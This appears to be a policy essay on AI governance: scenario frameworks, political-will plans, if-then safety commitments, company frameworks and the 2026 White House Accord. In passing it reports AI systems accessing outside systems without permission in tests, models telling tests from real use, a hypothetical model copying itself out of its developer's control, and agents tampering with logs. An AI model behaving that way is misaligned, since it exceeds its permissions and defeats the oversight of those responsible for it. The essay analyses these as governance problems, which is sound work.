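In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) apply similar reasoning to American foreign policy. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They describe eight possible worlds by combining two answers to each of three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether it is hard or easy for others to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or planning to copy it and spread it cheaply.

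| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a national effort like the Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, and manage shared risks with China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down enough for safety to keep up |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, and strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks |
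| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | If continuing to race, use a brief lead to build defences, and spread American systems abroad |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Fund research for the long term, and get AI into wide use early |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Make spreading American AI a core part of foreign policy |
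| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman tell policymakers to choose the world they think most likely and check each policy against it. Policymakers should then ask what would limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. Finally, they should hedge by finding out which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do harm if they have picked the wrong world. The government should keep a plan ready for each world, while the intelligence agencies watch for signs of a shift from one world to another. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is the kind of sign that would bear on the question of superintelligence.

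Chip export controls pass the test in only some worlds. They are most valuable in World 1 and still useful in World 5. In World 3 their value depends on why catching up is easy. If China has good chips of its own, the controls are essentially useless, but if it is copying American models, they can still slow it down. In World 7 they are less useful and may even hinder sales of American AI abroad. The case for the controls therefore depends largely on how easily China can catch up, which researchers can study, for example by measuring how long Chinese companies take to match each American advance. The history of the controls since 2022 also shows that easily reversed policies have a drawback, because rivals learn not to depend on them.

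Sullivan and Feldman use a method close to that of the think tank researchers but define success differently. Their framework aims to keep the United States ahead in as many futures as possible, so an American lead is close to a fixed goal. Delaney and colleagues treat whether to seek a larger lead as an open decision. The two groups differ even on developer cybersecurity. Sullivan and Feldman want to protect AI models in several worlds, but think secrecy would achieve little in World 7, where rivals can copy everything anyway.

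The framework also leaves out how hard it is to align a superintelligence. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies by timelines and alignment difficulty. It favours international cooperation if timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy. It favours seeking a strategic advantage if timelines are shorter or alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is very hard or timelines are extremely short, a worldwide moratorium may be necessary, although it is the least viable of the three.

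These two frameworks can give opposite advice in World 1. Sullivan and Feldman would have the government consider a Manhattan Project for AI. They also mention an agreement with China to hold back, but consider it fragile. If alignment is very hard, the Manhattan Project is the most dangerous option and the fragile agreement may be the only good one. Sullivan and Feldman say that once superintelligence is clearly within reach, they could add a question about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. By then, the government might have spent years on a programme that would be very hard to stop.

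### Plans for different amounts of political will

Scenarios mostly describe what AI and rival countries might do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research instead sorts plans by how much governments and companies are willing to do about the danger. Plan A requires enough will for a strong international agreement to slow AI down. Under Plan B, the US government helps American companies gain time for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading company uses up its lead over competitors to work on safety, without much help from government. Plan D is for a small group of worried employees at a company that mostly isn't willing to wait.

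This is useful because people can find the plan that fits what they have the power to do. An engineer can't sign a treaty, but can help install monitoring that catches an AI agent tampering with its logs. Some work, such as good monitoring of AI agents, would help under all four plans, whereas a method for inspecting Chinese data centres would help mainly under Plan A. The weakness is that political will can change, partly because of what people plan for. Someone who works only on Plan D does nothing to bring about Plan A, and if everyone does the same, the world will get Plan D.

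In July, a team that includes Greenblatt worked out the most ambitious plan at length in *AI 2040*, a recommendation from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay it until 2040. They agree to a verifiable ban on runaway self-improvement by AI and use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, and the average person becomes about 200 times richer over the 2030s.

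The step-by-step detail gives officials specific steps to disagree with. One enthusiastic reader had always wanted to know how the events in AI forecasts would happen, and thought this scenario showed how. The same reader asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies, which may be legal and might be popular with voters. A government that believes superintelligence is coming, and is as dangerous as the plan assumes, may well refuse to leave it in private hands.

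*AI 2040* describes a plan that its authors don't expect to happen. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they individually put its chances at 3–15% and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If the second figure applies once an agreement exists, the chance of getting an agreement that works for ten years is only about 2–8%. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs.

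That objection is right about the test, but it doesn't make the plan useless. A treaty with a small chance of success could still be worth pursuing if campaigning for it raised that chance noticeably without disrupting other plans. To judge this, a funder would need to know how much a given effort changes the odds, which they can't learn from a story in which the effort succeeds.

The deal also has to last while knowledge spreads. Its rules mostly govern the use of giant computing clusters, and they require research ideas to be public. Another reader feared that the research community would eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate of about 200% a year, the computing power needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Progress would presumably be slower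 without large experiments, but even a tenfold reduction every three years would cut the requirement by a factor of more than 2,000 over the same period.

China's part in the plan is just as uncertain. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and that AI rules would probably hurt the United States more. Trade is an imperfect guide, because Plan A relies on verification rather than good faith. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". A diplomat who thinks the plan's estimate of the odds is about right could reasonably begin there.

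### What happens when people play it out

People can also explore a future by acting it out. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise from 2018, players act as governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

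The games often went badly in similar ways. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments reacted slowly. Players stole model weights or algorithmic secrets in nearly every kind of game, which supports the case for developer cybersecurity. Teams often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and then several reached transformative AI at about the same time. The losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Players usually managed that only when a government imposed it, and even then they often deceived each other.

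Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to war. It also made them more willing to accept that China might "win" a race, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They concluded that governance proposals should work across a wide range of events, the same conclusion scenario planners reach on paper.

These lessons come from an expert's structured questioning of three senior facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave evaluating the participants to a separate study, so the 43 games don't show whether any official or executive later made a different decision. The patterns also depend partly on the rules. If designers make it fairly easy to catch up, several teams will often finish together, whatever would happen in reality. Organisers could learn more from records of decisions made before and after the games, the same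 kind of records that would help funders judge forecasting groups.

### Bland advice, surprises and vivid stories

Advice that suits every future can end up having little content, as with calls for better information or more expertise in government, which hardly anyone opposes. A recommendation is more useful if somebody would have to give something up to follow it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends, for example, that leading AI companies publicly share how far they have automated their research. The public would probably benefit whether that automation is dramatic or mundane, but the companies would have to reveal things they prefer to keep private, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings showed. The recommendation may therefore be low-regret for society but not for the companies that have to follow it.

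Favoring robust options can also mean passing over drastic ones. If a catastrophe is likely in only one scenario out of eight, and only an extreme measure would help there, a policy that does fairly well in the other seven may leave most of the danger in place. Sullivan and Feldman deal with this by looking at the worst scenarios separately, which is a good reason to prefer their procedure to counting the scenarios in which a policy works.

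No set of scenarios covers every possibility. In the Plateau scenario from Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, progress levels off by late 2026 amid an investment drought, but events have gone the other way. This doesn't count against the method, because the same set included a Takeoff scenario. An event that none of the scenarios includes is a more serious problem. A planner last year could easily have imagined the heads of AI companies agreeing to slow down without imagining that their own customers would sue them for it six days later. Planners can reduce this problem by revising their scenarios often, but they will still miss events that nobody has thought of.

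A detailed story also seems more likely than it is. If a scenario depends on ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 35% chance. Yet readers remember a story much better than a table, and they may start planning for the story. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that popular narratives about AI contain assumptions about risk and can narrow the range of policies that governments consider.

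*AI 2027* reached the US vice-president because it was vivid. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that it also predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026, and presents the sequel as a wish list, not another prediction. That good record makes readers more likely to mistake the sequel for a prediction. But one reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that politicians were the right audience at all, because much of the scenario would seem too strange to them.

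### Preparing society instead of predicting AI

Some people would rather make governments and societies better at coping with AI than plan for particular futures. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while governments build the expertise, legal powers and access to information they would need to regulate well later. LawAI says these measures make people safer without sacrificing much innovation. The approach is designed to be robust, since it would give a government more choices whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous.

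Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend a related position. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly and AI to transform society, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon the effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions and think policy has neglected society's resilience more than any other defence against AI.

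Resilience means that an attack or accident does less damage. Hospitals that can keep working after a cyberattack are more resilient, and so is a country that can detect a new disease quickly. Such measures appeal to decision-makers because they help against both human criminals and misaligned AI, and several would be worth having even without AI. People with very different forecasts also recommend them. BlueDot points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies end up close to radical optionality although their forecast is very different. Sullivan and Feldman make resilience the main task in World 3, where superintelligence spreads to everyone.

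The agreement covers less if AI advances quickly. If AI spreads only as fast as organisations can adopt it, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, governments have years to strengthen hospitals, software and laws. If AI systems can do the work of a whole company by 2028, attackers may find weaknesses faster than public bodies can fix them. Resilience also offers little protection against a system more capable than those defending against it, the case that worries Lifland and colleagues most.

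Keeping options open has a similar limit, because a government eventually has to use one of them. An if-then commitment is a promise made in advance to take a stated action if a stated danger appears. Without one, a government can keep building capacity and never decide that it is time to act.

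## Acting before the evidence is complete

A government that has kept its options open must still decide how much evidence of danger it needs before using one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

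Waiting for a better study is hard when AI models keep changing. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks this autumn. By the time a careful six-month trial of the first produced results, officials would probably have several newer models to worry about.

More than 100 experts wrote the report under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated a panel to advise the writers and comment on drafts. The writers control the text. They summarise research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. They make no policy recommendations, because their job is to give governments a common account of the science and leave policy choices to them.

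This restraint makes it much easier for governments to agree. Countries can accept the same description of the evidence even if they would never pass the same law. An official can also cite it at home without seeming to adopt another country's policy. Even so, the United States backed the first edition in 2025 but not this one.

The report helps to narrow the uncertainty, but the drawback is that readers have to decide for themselves what to do. For example, it finds that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. One minister could take this as a reason to demand more tests, and another as a reason not to base any rule on tests.

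### How much proof a rule needs

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" became common in 2024. Some came from researchers who feared that legislators would regulate on the basis of speculation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper, Casper and colleagues reply that evidence is indispensable, but that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. New or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones, however serious they are. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to disclose. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

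Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They list 15 measures that would help, such as incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. A legislature that wants proof of danger before it requires any of these measures may wait a long time, because most of that proof would come from the reports they produce.

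In METR's assessment, for example, Anthropic redacted evidence about the speed-up of its research. Outside research can't replace that evidence, but a disclosure rule could make it public.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should also help produce evidence faster, for instance by protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. The remaining dispute is mostly about rules that restrict what companies may build or release.

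For those rules, mistakes in either direction can be serious. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe and everyone will see it. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared early will still have its testing teams and technical staff.

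But this argument is much stronger for testing teams than for restrictions. A badly designed rule can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source developers and hold back defensive uses of AI. People easily overlook these harms because nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that, taken to extremes, the argument would justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

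Officials can reasonably ask for less proof when a rule imposes little burden, is reversible and is likely to produce information. A reasonable suspicion may justify requiring incident reports but not banning a training method. Officials still face a problem if a dangerous capability might appear before anyone has gathered the evidence needed to justify a stricter rule.

### How an if-then commitment works

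An if-then commitment lets people agree on a response before they agree on how likely the danger is. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice make a biological weapon loses little by promising strict safeguards in case it does. The commitment has four parts:

1. A threshold, which says what ability would be dangerous.
2. A test, which shows whether a model has it.
3. A response, which says what the developer must do if it does.
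4. A check by somebody who can tell whether the developer ran the test properly and kept the promise.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has all four. The table shows its commitment on biological and chemical weapons, as OpenAI revised it in April 2025.

| Part | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI calls this "High" capability |
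| Test | Automated evaluations that staff can run often, then closer study, for example with outside experts |
| Response | Before release, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and security controls to protect the model from theft |
| Check | An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them |

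In July 2025 OpenAI applied this commitment to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as High and released it with the extra safeguards.

This shows how a commitment can work on incomplete evidence. OpenAI only had to find that it couldn't comfortably rule out the danger, not prove that the system was dangerous. But the commitment leaves much to OpenAI's judgement, including what counts as "meaningful" help and when a safeguard reduces the risk "sufficiently". Everyone in the last row of the table belongs to the company.

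A made-up example shows how much depends on the test and on keeping the promise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of harm. Safeguards prevent all of that harm but have drawbacks equivalent to 10 units. Adding them to every model therefore leads to a loss of 10 units per model, while never adding them leads to an average loss of 20.

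Now suppose the company promises to add safeguards only if a test is positive. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the company always keeps its promise, the expected cost is:

0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

That is less than half the cost of adding safeguards to every model. But if the company keeps its promise only half the time, the cost rises to 12.3, and adding safeguards from the start would have been better. With these numbers, the commitment beats early action only if the company keeps its promise at least 65% of the time.

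A poor test does similar damage. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the expected cost is 11.8 even when the company always keeps its promise. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and this is therefore a serious problem for if-then commitments as well as for the people who design the tests.

### What companies did when they reached a threshold

Sixteen companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks of this kind, and others joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Several have since judged that a model had reached a threshold, or that they couldn't rule out that it had.

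| Date | Company and model | Threshold | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help for people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which Anthropic could not rule out | Released it with filters against questions about such weapons and stronger protection against theft |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Released it with extra safeguards |
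| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | An early warning level for help with similar weapons | Released it with extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High capability in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Released it with safeguards against cyber misuse |

In all four cases the company acted before it had proof, which is the best evidence that these commitments affect what companies do. But the company also released the model each time. The frameworks allow this because they call for safeguards rather than a halt, so the cases are weak evidence of whether a company would give up a valuable release if the safeguards weren't ready.

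The last case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI, which had written the framework and could revise it, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

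Companies have repeatedly revised their frameworks, and some of the changes made their promises easier to keep. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The following month, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

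Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. It had originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer includes a promise to pause even if rivals don't. Anthropic would delay development if it believed that it was the leader and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also requires regular public risk reports, including the August report that described the company's research speed-up.

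Anthropic reasoned that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. That is a fair point, and the companies' difficulty in slowing down together shows that the competitive pressure is real. But outsiders can rely much less on a promise that depends on who is ahead. A regulator can't easily tell which company is leading, and a company under pressure has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't ahead.

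People can still disagree about whether a company has crossed a numerical threshold. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic fall on both sides of the company's threshold of two, depending on the method of analysis. If nobody chose the method in advance, the company can pick among the results after seeing them.

The clearest halt of the past year was OpenAI's two-week training pause, which came after the Hugging Face break-in, not from a capability threshold. Incidents like this are harder to dispute than a test score, but a framework under which developers act only after an incident has lost its main advantage, which is letting them act before the harm.

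Outside ratings suggest that the frameworks cover some dangers much better than others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ overall in its July 2025 AI Safety Index, and none more than a D for its plans to control systems smarter than people. The index measures what companies disclose as well as what they do, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly.

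California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can therefore enforce the actions a developer has promised to take, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the companies still write the promises, and they can weaken them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with clear and demanding commitments is therefore easier to sue than one with vague commitments, which could lead the whole industry to write vaguer ones.

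### What everyone else would do

A company's internal threshold gives other organisations little guidance on what to do when a model crosses it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that company frameworks concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens if prevention fails. Mengesha credits companies with clear internal triggers and firm commitments to withhold a model without the required safeguards, though the paper relies on framework versions from 2023 to 2025. It finds no agreed way to pass on a warning and no common knowledge of how the main organisations would act once their triggers fired.

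In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable. It isn't clear whether this is a minor security breach or the start of something worse. The developer, the cloud company whose computers the model is using and several government agencies might all have to act, and they could be discussing it with one another for the first time.

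Uncertainty about other people's plans can also weaken prevention. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players can avoid a disaster only if enough of them contribute. When the players don't know where the threshold for disaster is, cooperation collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player becomes less confident that the others will contribute, so contributing looks more like a waste. AI developers are in much the same position, because they disagree about what level of capability is dangerous and don't know what their rivals would do if they reached it.

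Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and contradictions. If a developer's plan assumes that its cloud provider will shut down certain machines within an hour, but the provider's plan allows a day, the two companies can find out before an emergency.

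Other fields already have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for describing nuclear incidents. AI incidents are harder to classify, since a cyberattack that disables a laboratory's controls might also become a biosafety problem. Governments also developed the older systems through decades of practice, and they may not have that long with AI. Mengesha would therefore start small, with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, first within one country or between two allies.

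Companies have reasons to resist publishing plans, because a published plan limits their freedom later and ambiguity helps them negotiate with regulators and rivals. They might also file impressive plans that they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. To discourage this, Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set for action were met. The bond would have to be worth more to the company than what it gains by not acting, which could be an enormous sum for the release of a leading model.

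Sharing plans could still be useful without bonds, because a government that knows a company's plan is weak can prepare for it to fail. Mengesha thinks transparency alone might greatly improve coordination. This is plausible in a sudden emergency, when everyone wants the danger to stop and mainly needs to know who does what, but less plausible when a company is deciding whether to delay a release, because it may know what it ought to do and not want to do it.

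### Triggers for governments

Governments can also decide in advance what would make them change their plans. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make officials revise any plan that assumes long timelines. One is AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

The second trigger may already have fired, depending on how one counts. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. But agents at the company put in 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour, or 76% of the total. Neither figure is conclusive, because an hour of agent effort may achieve less than an hour of a researcher's. The first trigger is also unclear, because it doesn't specify how often the AI has to succeed.

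A government also needs different triggers for different policies. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

| Policy | What should prompt action | What has to be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, even if the company hasn't released the model | Access to unreleased models, and staff who can test them |
| Innovation, such as research and training | Nothing in particular, since the support should be continuous | Steady funding, because research programmes and skills take years to build |
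| Help for workers | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Unemployment insurance and retraining schemes that can expand quickly |

Deciding separately for each risk whether to wait for evidence is a practical answer to much of the evidence dilemma. A labour ministry can wait for data on jobs if it has already built the programmes to respond, but a security agency that waits for data on attacks will act too late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the labour policy could fail if AI replaces many workers suddenly, because there may be no new jobs to retrain them for.

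Sarma and colleagues would use the indicators to organise regular assessments, without promising particular actions. They warn against treating the indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute their importance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

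This caution is reasonable, but it doesn't require anyone to act. RAND can only advise, and an official who sees a trigger fire could do nothing. A government could commit to a procedure and still keep its flexibility. For example, a law could name an official who must publish a reassessment within 30 days of a trigger firing, explaining what will change or why nothing should. The official would then have to make a decision, though it could still be a bad one.

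### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent attempt to get companies to bind themselves is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. METR counted these six among twelve companies with frameworks, and the other six, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

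*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The first is internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and ensure that models don't hack into other systems. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

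The clause on hacking followed disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models in test environments accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Evidence of actual failures seems to have led companies and the government to act quite quickly in this case, although the result was a voluntary promise.

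The Accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The administration then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems, and has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. Casper and colleagues want measures like these that produce evidence,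 but companies' reports would be more complete if the law required them. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The Accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the companies accepted the following deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports from a White House statement.

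| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (an aim rather than a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

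The deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can check on New Year's Day whether a company has named an auditor. But their order is awkward. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have only the company's own aims to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards take effect, when there will be little compliance to review. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

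### What the standards must settle by 31 January

As an if-then commitment, the Accord has strong provisions for checking compliance but weak requirements for companies to comply with. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the Accord's test of whether controls are "operating as intended", which three layers of people check, but the published terms don't say what level of capability is dangerous. A company could have excellent controls for measuring a model's ability to help make a weapon, pass every audit, and release the model whatever the measurements showed. The standards therefore need thresholds, or at least a requirement that each company set and publish its own.

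They also need to say what a company must do when a model crosses a threshold. The Accord asks companies to fix the problems they find, but some may take months to fix. It matters a great deal whether the company has to stop using the model in the meantime, restrict it to a few staff or only start work on a repair. For the controls on hacking, a sensible minimum would be to cut a misbehaving agent's access to outside systems at once and restore it only after someone independent has looked at the cause.

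Which models count is also unsettled. The Accord covers training as well as use by customers, which is important because several of this year's break-ins came from models under test. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement on ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The standards should make clear that these models include agents working inside the company, which can do harm long before a product is ready for release.

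The auditors' value will depend mostly on their access and their freedom to publish. If each company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides what the public may see, a favourable audit won't mean much. The standards could require the auditor to write a public summary that lists what the company withheld and why. They should also set a date for the first audit.

It isn't clear whether there will be one set of standards or six. "Minimum internal standards" could mean that each company writes its own, so the least careful company would set the real minimum. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, may instead let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The companies have already agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. A common standard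 would be easier to audit and would reduce the fear of falling behind a laxer rival. But the companies would be writing it for themselves, and the lawsuit over a joint slowdown gives their lawyers a reason to keep any limits on releases out of it.

The government could supply some independence. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and has renegotiated earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements cover four of the six signatories. If only the center's tests counted under the standards, a company couldn't choose a more convenient method after seeing its results.

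Finally, somebody has to decide what happens to a company that misses a deadline or ignores its own standard. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to correct problems, but the Accord gives them no penalty to impose. Their 120 days end less than two weeks after the standards are due, which leaves just enough time to read the standards and say whether they should become law.
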